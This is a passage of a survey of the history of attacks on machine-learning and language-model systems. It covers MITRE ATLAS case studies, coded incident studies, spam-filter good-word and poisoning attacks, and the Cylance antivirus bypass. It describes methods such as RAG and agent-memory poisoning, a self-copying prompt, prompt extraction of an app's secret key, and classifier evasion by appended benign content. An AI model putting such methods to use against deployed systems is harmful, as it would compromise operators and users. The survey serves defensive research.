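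The spring 2025 release added 19 techniques, several of them against retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents for a language model to use in its answer. An attacker who can plant a document in the collection can influence the answer. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* mentions two case studies of this type, one on the hijacking of financial transactions through a company's AI assistant and one on Morris II, a prompt that copies itself between systems like a computer worm.

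In September 2025 MITRE added techniques for attacking AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. These techniques plant false content in an agent's memory, change its configuration or use its tools to send stolen data out. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents. Trend Micro contributed what it describes as the first ATLAS case study of an attack through the cloud and container software on which AI systems run. Such contributions widen the catalogue but also make it partly reflect what its contributors test and sell.

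### Exercises, incidents and the maturity field

Many of the case studies in ATLAS are tests, though descriptions of ATLAS, such as EC-Council's, often call them "real-world". MITRE marks each case study as an exercise or an incident, and twelve of the 17 oldest by number are exercises. In five of those twelve, the attackers were employees of a company testing its own products.

Of the five incidents, only the camera hijack and Tay are clear cases of hostile outsiders making an AI system in use misbehave. In one of the other three, an outside researcher found that Clearview AI, a face-search company, had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register for access. In another, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and stole data from the computers that installed it. The attack affected AI developers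 but did not deceive any model. In the third, a burst of near-identical ransomware samples appeared on a virus-sharing platform. MITRE calls this poisoning, but does not know who sent the samples and does not report that they corrupted any model.

Since September 2025 the data have also included a "technique maturity" field, which rates the evidence that a technique works:

- **Feasible:** it has worked in a research or academic setting.
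- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realised:** a hostile actor has used it in a real incident.

The field helps historians separate the discovery of an attack from its first criminal use. They can then see whether a defence was a precaution, introduced between the two events, or came later, possibly in response to harm.

The rating has limits as historical evidence. It covers a technique as a whole, so a single incident is enough to make it "realised". The technique Consumer Hardware, for example, has that rating because fraudsters bought phones. The data file gives the current rating without a date, so finding out when a technique passed from demonstrated to realised means comparing successive releases or finding the earliest incident that used it. Mitigations have no such rating. MITRE labels them by type and by the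 phase of a system's life in which they apply, but a link between a mitigation and a technique is not evidence that the mitigation has ever stopped an attack.

### Dating a countermeasure from its release

MITRE publishes dated versions of ATLAS, so a historian can find the first release that contains a given mitigation. By that date, the compilers had recognised the measure as relevant to attacks on AI, but engineers may have used it long before. For example, the ATLAS mitigations for the supply chain of models and software include code signing, which lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has altered it. Software companies were signing code for many years before ATLAS existed, and the 2021 release notes list no mitigations. A historian can therefore infer little from code signing's date of entry about when anyone first protected a model with it.

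The delay between an attack and its case study varies. Users provoked Tay in March 2016, but its case study is dated October 2020, four and a half years later. Much of that delay arose because the catalogue did not exist in 2016. In January 2023 a user attacked MathGPT, an app that turned mathematical questions into computer code and ran the code. He asked it to write code that displayed its settings, and so obtained the secret key with which the app paid for its language model. That case study is dated 1 March 2023, little more than a month after the attack. Delays should shrink now that MITRE publishes monthly releases and rapid reports. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) announced one such report, an investigation of the agent OpenClaw.

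The creation dates in the data file need checking. The PyTorch case study is dated 3 February 2022, ten months before the attack it describes. Two other case studies have the same date, although MITRE had already announced them as new in its October 2021 release notes. Release notes are more reliable than dates in the data file, and two sources that agree are more reliable than either alone.

The text of a case study is sometimes a better source on defences than the list of mitigations, because it can record what a named organisation did and when, which a general entry such as "code signing" can't. Three of the 17 oldest case studies describe the developers' response. Microsoft shut Tay down within 24 hours. PyTorch's developers renamed the component that the attacker had imitated and removed the old dependency. The teams behind MathGPT and its hosting platform filtered certain prompts and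 replaced the stolen key. None of the three case studies describes what happened after these measures, so it is unclear whether a reworded request would have got past MathGPT's filter.

### Attacks missing from ATLAS

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for threats that ATLAS had missed. They collected 93 threats, with 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from peer-reviewed papers. They also examined 854 code repositories for weaknesses in machine-learning software. They used a system of language-model agents to go through more than 300 articles and extract the attackers' methods, the weaknesses they exploited and the stages of development they targeted.

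Reported threats outside ATLAS's coverage include stealing commercial language models through their paid interfaces and extracting memorised data from a model. In a newer attack, the attacker repeatedly asks the target model to compare candidate inputs and uses its answers to improve the next attempt, until one works as a jailbreak.

Some of these gaps are smaller than they sound. ATLAS already had a technique for stealing information through a model's query interface, and one of its earliest case studies describes how researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services by querying them. It lacked the application to commercial language models. Foundjem and colleagues also seem to have used an old copy of ATLAS or a selection from it, since they include 26 entries and the catalogue had 33 case studies by September 2025. They call those 26 "real-world incidents", though many early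 ATLAS cases were exercises. They also give GPT-2 as an example of a convolutional network, a design for images, when it is a language model of a different design. These errors are a reason to check the individual threats before relying on the totals.

Other comparisons found different omissions. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) names five attacks that it could not match to ATLAS. Two infer private attributes of individuals or general properties of the training data. The others are stealing a prompt, retraining a model for hostile purposes, and Rowhammer, which corrupts a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead, and for not prescribing controls. The reliance on documented attacks is a drawback for a company planning its defences,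 but it makes ATLAS more useful to a historian, who needs attacks that somebody carried out. Cisco also found the coverage of agents incomplete, whereas *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, published three months later, counts attacks on trust between agents among the catalogue's strengths. ATLAS changes so quickly that any list of its gaps needs a date and a version number.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

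The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is a second catalogue of weaknesses in AI systems. Each entry has a number, a risk domain, a narrower category, a stage of development and the names of the organisations involved. The camera hijack is entry AVID-2023-V005, filed under security as an "adversarial example" at the deployment stage. That term fits a doctored image better than a video of the right face from a false camera, and the eight steps ATLAS uses to describe the attack are far more informative. AVID is still useful for cross-checking because the catalogues overlap. The ATLAS case study of Tay cites both its AVID entry and its number in the AI Incident Database, so a researcher who combines the three catalogues can avoid counting Tay three times.

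## Four studies that coded incidents for causes and remedies

The incident databases and attack catalogues describe individual cases. To find out which causes and remedies are common, researchers have to code many cases by the same scheme and count the results. Four studies from 2024 to 2026 did this for collections that include attacks on AI. The smallest covers 32 incidents, and the largest began with 9,705 news articles.

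### Attacks that began with ordinary security lapses

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and Krombholz (2022) surveyed people who build machine-learning systems and found that evasion and poisoning attacks occur in practice, though less often than ordinary security incidents. Few of these attacks become public, and public accounts seldom establish what the attacker wanted or how the company could have prevented the attack.

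*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected incidents into a database of 32 AI security incidents. It analysed each attacker's target and goal, the factors that influenced the attack, its causes and the available mitigations.

Many of the incidents happened because an organisation had not followed established good practice in security and privacy. One example is Clearview AI's misconfigured code repository, which the company could have prevented with well-known measures.

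Grosse and colleagues suggest that access control may help somewhat against direct attacks on a model, but they found little scientific work on best practice. Access control can do much less for a public chatbot, which has to accept messages from strangers.

The finding can't be much more precise than "many", because it rests on only 32 incidents. If half of them had a particular cause, the 95% confidence interval for that share would run from about 34% to 66%, even if the incidents were a random sample of all attacks. The sample is not random, because it includes only attacks that somebody reported. Ordinary lapses may also be over-represented among the identified causes, since an investigator can recognise an unprotected server more easily than a weakness inside a model.

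### 240 incidents and one coder

*SoK* (2024), by May, Krüger and Leich, covers a larger and more varied group of incidents. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security. In January 2024, Richard May downloaded about 2,400 entries from four collections: 1,294 from AIAAIC, 632 from the AI Incident Database, 423 from the map Where in the World Is AI?, and 48 from AVID.

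An entry qualified if it described an actual event between 2014 and 2023, its sources were still available, and the event posed a risk to safety, security or both. Safety here means that a system does not harm its users or surroundings, and security means that it is protected against unauthorised parties. May's first pass left 648 entries, but almost a third were duplicates because the collections overlap. He removed these, then discarded another 202 entries that were only weakly connected to the subject. Of the final 240 incidents, 183 came from AIAAIC.

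May coded every incident himself. He recorded the system's domain, technology and purpose, the origin of the incident, the risks, any serious consequences and the harm. He also used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, and then named the groups.

Of the incidents, 132 involved only safety, 62 only security, and 46 both. Cars dominated the safety group, with 50 incidents involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Generative AI was involved in 29 incidents in the security group. Security-only incidents rose from 11 in 2022 to 26 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, although greater press interest in chatbots may explain part of the increase.

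The most important field for the history of attacks is origin, which is either "misuse" (someone used the system wrongly) or "misbehaviour" (the system did something its makers had not intended). Each value applies to 31 of the 62 security incidents, but neither corresponds to an attack on AI. Misuse includes both a prompt injection against a Twitter bot and phishing emails that criminals wrote with a chatbot. Misbehaviour includes a failure of Apple's Face ID to tell nearly identical people apart and apparently also the Shanghai camera hijack, which was a planned fraud. Anyone who wanted to count attacks would have to recode all 108 incidents that involved security.

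The requirement for an actual event also allowed cases in which somebody had detected a weakness but nobody had maliciously exploited it. These made up 25 of the 62 security incidents. The AI Incident Database would classify most such cases as issues rather than incidents.

The coding has no separate field for remedies. It lists them under "internal harms", meaning costs to the organisation responsible for the system, which is reasonable from a company's point of view because updating a system costs money. For the 108 incidents that involved security, May and colleagues list 15 system updates and eight suspensions, and in 71 cases they could not specify any harm. One of the updates followed the camera hijack. MITRE's case study does not mention this update, so the coding adds to the record, but May and colleagues do not explain what the update changed or whether anyone later tried the same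 attack.

### Measuring agreement between coders

May checked his own classifications, so he would probably have missed any mistake he made consistently. A common safeguard is to have a second person code the same records independently and then compare the results.

The simplest measure is the share of records on which the two coders agree. This can be misleading because coders will sometimes agree by chance, especially if one category is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for chance:

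κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether each was an attack on AI. Each coder labels ten incidents as attacks, but only five incidents are on both lists. They therefore agree on five attacks and 85 other incidents, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. The probability that both would say "attack" by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and for "other" it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so *p*ₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

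The coders agreed on 90% of the incidents, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them labelled as attacks. Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal for attacks on AI because they make up only a few per cent of the general incident databases. A coder who never used the label "attack" would agree with a careful colleague on more than 90% of the entries, but their kappa would be 0.

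For ordered categories, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones. On a severity scale, for example, a disagreement between "minor" and "moderate" would lower the kappa less than one between "minor" and "fatal".

Kappa measures how much coders agree, but coders who agree can still be wrong. If two coders believe that every offensive chatbot reply results from poisoning, they will agree about Microsoft's Tay without having established what happened. To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare the codes with reference answers, which someone also has to decide.

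### Responses reported in the news

In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) did most of the coding with GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rather than by hand. They took 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and kept those that mentioned a response to the incident. The paper gives the number kept as 6,893 in most places and 6,902 in one, about 71% of the total either way.

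The model first extracted the responses from each article, with instructions not to infer anything that the text did not state. It then worked through these responses in batches of 2,000 incidents and proposed a set of categories for each batch. The researchers compared the proposals by hand with an existing taxonomy from MIT, which had grouped 831 measures from 13 published documents into four categories. They sorted whatever did not fit into four new ones:

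| New category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Withdrawing a feature, pausing a launch |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, investigations, fines |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, sanctions, bans on buying a product |
| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to remove content |

Finally, the model labelled the responses in each article with up to five of 32 subcategories, 23 from MIT and nine new. Two of the new subcategories, for investigations and for training and support, belong to MIT's original categories. Of the 23,994 labels the model assigned, 9,629 (40%) were for new subcategories. Popchanovska and colleagues call this a 67% expansion of the taxonomy, but 67% is the ratio of those 9,629 labels to the 14,365 for old subcategories, while the number of subcategories grew by 39%.

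The 40% still suggests that published guidance leaves out much of what happens after an AI incident. MIT's source documents recommend ways to manage risk, whereas news articles often report what victims, courts and governments did after something went wrong.

This study's "mitigations" include responses that don't protect anyone. The model extracted YouTube's removal of more than 50 channels from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, along with the company's apology and its statement that it acts quickly when it finds inappropriate content. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance and denial serve to limit liability rather than reduce harm. In a history of defences, a company's denial might help explain why no fix followed, but it should not count as a fix.

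Technical measures have a much smaller place in the scheme. MIT's "Technical & Security Controls" category contains four of the 32 subcategories: model security, model alignment, safety engineering and content. These four must account for less than 60% of the labels, since the new subcategories took 40% and the remainder also includes audits, monitoring, disclosure and company governance. A researcher who knew the exact share still couldn't tell how often developers answer an attack with a technical defence, because the articles cover every kind of AI harm, including lawyers who filed court documents with citations that a chatbot had made up. The researcher would first have to pick out the attacks.

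Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 randomly chosen texts by hand and examined a 5% sample each time they revised the instructions to the model. They counted a label as accurate if they agreed that it fitted, and did not report a kappa. Different instructions changed the share of labels in each category by only 1–3%. This is good evidence that the results are stable, but the model could still make the same error consistently, such as labelling apologies as remedies. Checking labels that a model has already assigned may also be too lenient, because reviewers can easily accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

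### Three language models and the OWASP ranking

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, uses practitioners' judgements to rank the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares those judgements with public records. Both authors help to lead the OWASP list, and their analysis has not been peer reviewed.

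Lambros and Wilson collected 7,714 records from AIAAIC and from keyword searches for AI-related entries in three databases of software vulnerabilities, including the CVE list. They obtained usable labels for 6,639 records, of which only 342 came from AIAAIC and 6,297 came from the vulnerability databases. They call all the records "incidents", although most describe vulnerabilities.

Three language models, Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3, separately assigned each record to one of 20 risk categories or marked it as out of scope, and their votes decided the label.

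To measure the models' accuracy, one of the researchers prepared an answer key of 1,200 records. He first labelled each record from its text alone, so that the models wouldn't influence his judgement, then looked at their votes and made a final decision. His first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and his final label differed in 553 cases, or 46%. If both figures cover all 1,200 records, he switched to the models' answer in about 350 cases or more after seeing it. The votes may have alerted him to things he had missed, or he may have deferred to them. A second reviewer could have helped settle which, and Lambros and Wilson call the lack of one their central limitation.

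Precision, the share of records given a label that actually fit it, varied greatly between categories. It was 93% for prompt injection, 31% for the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, and 13% for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that AI systems use to search documents. Attackers often expose hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection, so one record can fit both categories.

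Researchers can correct a count for such errors if they also know the recall, which is the share of the true cases that the models found:

true number = labelled number × precision / recall

If the models assign 200 records to a category, with 13% precision and 50% recall, 26 of the labels are right and the true number of cases is 52. Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate statistical model that also tracks the uncertainty in each figure. But for 16 of the 20 categories, they had no direct measurement of recall in the AIAAIC records and assumed it was roughly 1%. In the simple calculation above, that would multiply the number of correct labels by about 100, so such an assumption can affect the result more than the records do.

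They also tried the classification on a second set of 46 incidents involving AI agents, which another OWASP group had selected independently. The classification reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. With 20 equally common categories, chance would produce 5% agreement, so kappa would be (0.26 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.22. The real categories are not equally common, which probably raises chance agreement and lowers kappa further.

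The test is small. If each incident had one label, 26% means 12 matches out of 46, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 40%. The mismatches could also mean either that the models misread the incidents or that the other group drew the boundaries between categories differently, and the test can't show which. A match on about one label in four is a poor basis for trusting the models' coding of attacks on agents, though Lambros and Wilson present the result as modest corroboration.

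### How well the OWASP ranking held up

The practitioners' ranking came from about 29 people. It differed most from the ranking based on the records in these five categories, out of 20:

| Risk | Practitioners' rank | Rank from records (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's lasting memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Attacks through tool connections | 7 | 16 (6–20) |
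| Misinformation | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Use of language models as weapons | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

Lambros and Wilson calculated a weighted kappa of 0.20 between two rankings for the 17 categories they could compare, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes 0, the rankings may agree no better than chance. This kappa is not evidence about how well the coders agreed.

They nevertheless describe the practitioners' ranking as robust. Their main evidence comes from testing whether a different classifier would change the ranking based on the records. Four language models relabelled the records in the answer key, and none scored higher than the original classifier. The original classifier's ordering of the risks had a correlation of 0.918 with the order in the answer key. Three of the four models appear to be the same ones that did the original coding, which would make the test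 less independent than it sounds. Even if a different classifier produced the same records-based ranking, that ranking could still disagree with the practitioners'.

OWASP's August 2026 list ranks prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information highest, as in 2025. This stability was largely a result of the method, which gave the practitioners' vote a weight of 75% and the records 25%. For three risks, including data and model poisoning, the records were too weak to use, so the vote alone decided the position.

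The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how the classifier treated irrelevant records. In one place, it reports that the models' consensus put 2,394 records out of scope. In another, it reports that the classifier never used that label and forced every record into a risk category, although about 38% of the records in the answer key belonged in none of them. If the second account is right, the counts for some categories include many records unrelated to language-model security.

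Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records because developers actively defend against it, which makes successful public attacks rarer. This is possible, but the data cannot show it. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in particular software products, and a company whose own chatbot is attacked this way may have no reason to file an entry. The rank is also very uncertain, since its interval of 4 to 18 covers most of the list.

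### Common responses and effective defences

The four studies count different things, so their results cannot be added together or treated as independent confirmation of one another. Grosse and colleagues and May and colleagues count incidents, Popchanovska and colleagues count articles, and Lambros and Wilson count mostly vulnerabilities. Three of them draw on AIAAIC, so some of the same events probably appear in all three. Popchanovska and colleagues do not describe removing duplicates, so a widely reported incident could have contributed many labels, and an obscure attack with a better documented fix only a few.

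None of the studies measures whether a remedy worked. Despite the question in their title, Popchanovska and colleagues count what organisations reportedly did. For example, Air Canada suspended its chatbot after having to refund a customer because of it. This stopped further mistakes by that chatbot but didn't show how to make a chatbot more reliable. Some responses may be common because they are cheap or easy to announce, and a company may keep quiet about an effective defence so that attackers don't learn how it works.

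To tell whether a defence worked, researchers would need to know how often the same kind of attack succeeded before and after the change, and whether attackers were still trying. May and colleagues record that an update followed the camera hijack, but they have no later observations to compare with the hijack.

The finding about ordinary security lapses has a similar limit, because a database of attacks contains no companies that escaped attack. Suppose 60% of the attacked companies had weak access control. If only 20% of comparable companies that escaped attack had the same weakness, that would suggest access control helps. If 60% of them had it too, the weakness would be common but would do little to explain which companies were attacked.

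## Spam and malware filters

Research on spam filters includes some of the before-and-after measurements missing from the coded collections of incidents. It also covers one of the oldest documented contests between a learning system and people trying to evade it. Spammers had found a weakness in these filters by the early 2000s, and a closely related one was found in a commercial malware detector in 2019.

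### How a word-based filter scores a message

A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, learns from mail that people have already labelled as spam or legitimate. It compares how often each word occurs in the two groups, and the logarithm of that ratio becomes the word's weight. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold:

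score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the threshold is 4.6, which means odds of 100 to 1 that a message is spam. An advertisement contains three suspicious words, and the spammer adds two innocent ones:

| Word | Frequency in spam compared with legitimate mail | Weight | Running score |
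|---|---|---|---|
| free | 10 times | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| pills | 20 times | +3.0 | 5.3 |
| offer | 5 times | +1.6 | 6.9 |
| meeting (added) | one fifth | −1.6 | 5.3 |
| attached (added) | one quarter | −1.4 | 3.9 |

The original advertisement scores 6.9, so the filter blocks it. With the two extra words it scores 3.9 and reaches the inbox, although the sales pitch is unchanged. The filter is "naive" because it treats words as independent, so "meeting" lowers the score even in a message that also contains "pills". Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch the message but also block more legitimate mail.

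*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that naive Bayes spam filters worked well at first, but that spammers soon learned to insert innocent words, which researchers call a good-word attack, and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. Developers adapted the filters by hand, and spammers moved on to new tricks.

### The filter and the spammer as players in a game

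To automate part of that manual work, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the filter and the spammer as players who gain and lose points. In one version, the spammer gains 20 points for each spam message delivered and loses one for each word added, so adding more than 20 words is not worthwhile. The filter gains a point for a correct decision and loses one for letting spam through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the experiment.

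The spammer looks for the cheapest changes that bring a message below the threshold. The filter then reasons backwards from the message it receives, *x*′, to the spam messages that the spammer could have started with:

P(*x*′ | spam, after changes) = Σ P(*x* | spam), summed over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x*′

A message that scores just below the spam threshold is suspicious, because a spammer would add only as many words as needed to get it past the filter.

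Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. At the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adjusted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spam messages, while the ordinary filter missed 408.

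This defence relied on strong assumptions. Each player knew the other's costs, and the spammer knew the ordinary filter's weights but did not know that the filter had been adjusted, so the main test did not involve an adaptive attack.

In a repeated version of the game, the spammer learned from the adjusted filter's decisions after each round. The adjusted filter still did much better than the ordinary one, but the contest never settled. Once the spammer overused a word that the filter treated as innocent, the word stopped helping and the spammer dropped it. The filter then came to treat the word as innocent again, and the spammer could go back to it. If real filters behave this way, an old attack may disappear for a while and then return.

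### Good words and the case for retraining

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured what spammers could do with less knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter's weights are chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. With both set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter.

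Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

| Spammer's access to the filter | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None, guessing from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
| About 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| About 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words made a spam message more likely to be caught, because so much spam already contained them. The successful guesses were words that appeared in a public collection of spam but were far more common in ordinary texts such as news articles.

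Lowd and Meek tested a spam filter that was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail but much easier to beat once the spammer could send test messages. It was vulnerable because it gave a few words very large weights. When they retrained it with smaller weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

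They rejected two other defences. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can hide the list in plausible text. The filter could also deliberately misclassify some messages to confuse anyone testing it, but this would misdirect real mail, and a spammer could compensate by sending more test messages.

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, attacks that used test messages reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After being retrained on examples of the attack, the filters blocked about as much of the spam altered by the attack as they had blocked of ordinary spam before.

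The test attacks seem to have used the same word lists as the retraining examples, so the evaluation was closer to a static test than to an adaptive attack. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Retraining also needs a constant supply of newly labelled mail.

Another 2005 paper, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, presented efficient ways to learn enough about a linear filter to attack it. This removed the 2004 game's assumption that the attacker already knew everything about the filter.

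### Changing what the filter looks at

Some proposed defences changed the evidence a filter used. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to ignore common words, or to treat a word as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses it. The filter would then lose any evidence those words provided.

Mail services can also use sender reputation, a score based on the past behaviour of the address or server that sent a message. Adding innocent words to a message does not change that score. However, legitimate new senders have no history to score, and a spammer who hijacks an established account gets its good score.

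Spammers also evaded text filters by putting their messages inside images. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of research on attacks against machine learning, dates this tactic to 2005. After large volumes of image spam arrived in 2006 and 2007, developers compared attachments with known spam images and used text-recognition software to read the words. Spammers added random visual noise to defeat both measures, and researchers responded with classifiers that used the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, but the review does not establish that the classifiers caused the decline.

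### Poisoning a filter through its training data

Retraining also has a weakness, because spammers write some of the mail that a filter learns from. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads.

The attacker sends spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. The recipient correctly labels it as spam, and the filter learns to associate those ordinary words with spam. It then starts blocking legitimate mail, and the recipient may eventually turn it off. Dalvi and colleagues had excluded this possibility by assuming that nobody had tampered with the training data.

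SpamBayes calculates a basic score for each word from the share of spam and the share of legitimate mail that contain it:

word score = share of spam / (share of spam + share of legitimate mail)

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "plumber" appears in 4 of the spam messages and 40 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.09, which is low. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, its score rises to 0.72. A small number of messages can do this because "plumber" was rare before the attack. Legitimate mail contains many such words.

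Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that, at 2% of the training set, they contained about six times as many words and other text fragments as all the original mail. A limit on message length might have stopped this version of the attack, though Nelson and colleagues thought attackers could adapt to such checks.

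They also tested a narrower attack, in which a company tries to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to include. When the attacker sent 300 messages and guessed 30% of the words correctly, the attack changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 target messages.

The more successful of their two defences screened the training data. It trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected the message if including it made the results much worse. In a preliminary test, this caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the narrow attack, whose damage appeared only when the targeted bid arrived. It also required several extra rounds of training for every message screened.

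The second defence adjusted the filter's thresholds to suit the poisoned data. Legitimate mail no longer went into the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages. Nelson and colleagues call both defences successful, but the second left users to sort most of the spam themselves.

### A history that began before image classifiers

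Biggio and Roli trace the study of adversarial attacks to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and Lowd and Meek soon after. They describe the altered spam messages in those studies as the first adversarial examples against linear spam classifiers. Many researchers later dated the field from the work of Szegedy and colleagues on image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, a view Biggio and Roli call the "primary misconception" about the field.

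Biggio and Roli reconstructed the history of research on adversarial attacks from dated papers and academic meetings. A 2006 paper classified attacks on training data and on finished models, and a major machine-learning conference held a workshop on the subject in 2007. A separate workshop series on AI and security held its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli argue that researchers working on image classifiers independently rediscovered effects that the earlier work had explored.

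Both of them had studied attacks on filters before 2014, so the earlier date also gives their own work a larger place in the history, but the dates of the papers and meetings support their argument. The exact starting point depends on the definition, since they also mention an earlier study in which researchers fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers. Their date marks the start of the research. The attacks began earlier, since spammers were already adding innocent words to their messages when Dalvi and colleagues wrote their paper.

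### The Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019, the Australian company Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that relied heavily on machine learning. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) explains that Cylance had given certain trusted programs special treatment to avoid false alarms. Skylight's researchers copied text from one of these programs, an online game, and added it to malicious files without changing the malicious code, just as a good-word attack adds words to a spam message without changing the sales pitch.

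The product scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). The added text moved the WannaCry ransomware's score from −1,000 to 545. The researchers also ran altered malware on a machine protected by the product, and the product did not stop it.

Reported success rates for the bypass differ. Vice gives about 84% for a sample of 384 malicious files, while TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's own figure of "close to 90%". Cylance reported 50% from internal tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities. Cylance may have used different files or counted success differently. The notice concludes that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

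Skylight had not told Cylance about the problem before publishing, as Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, points out. Within three days, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had fixed its cloud-based scoring and announced an update for customers' computers. It disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as "universal", and described three changes:

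- The software that extracts features from a file would check for tampering.
- The model would detect when some features had too much influence on the score.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told Vice that a fix could be costly, because Cylance had introduced the special treatment to stop false alarms about games. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, expected retraining to be quick. He said the company normally retrained its models about every six months. Lowd and Meek's advice would suggest retraining much more often for a system under attack.

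The CERT Coordination Center expected the changes to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering, and recommended other layers of detection alongside the patch.

Unusually, an outside organisation tested the fix in this case. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's techniques and some others, and that the updated product detected every variation. This is better evidence than the announcement of a patch, but Cylance requested the test, and its summary gives neither the number of files nor the rate of false alarms. Without that rate, readers cannot tell whether the fix had the drawback that Ashkenazy predicted.

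Public catalogues record different parts of the Cylance bypass. The CERT Coordination Center gave the flaw the number VU#489481 but listed no CVE number. The AI Incident Database stores Vice's article and BlackBerry Cylance's first statement as separate reports. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, which reproduces the ATLAS case study, labels the attack an exercise.

AVID filed the case in 2023 as an adversarial example and repeated the claim that the added text was a "universal bypass". Its entry does not mention the company's objection, the fix or the retest, so a historian who relied on it alone would miss the best evidence on the defence.

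### Copying Proofpoint's mail scorer

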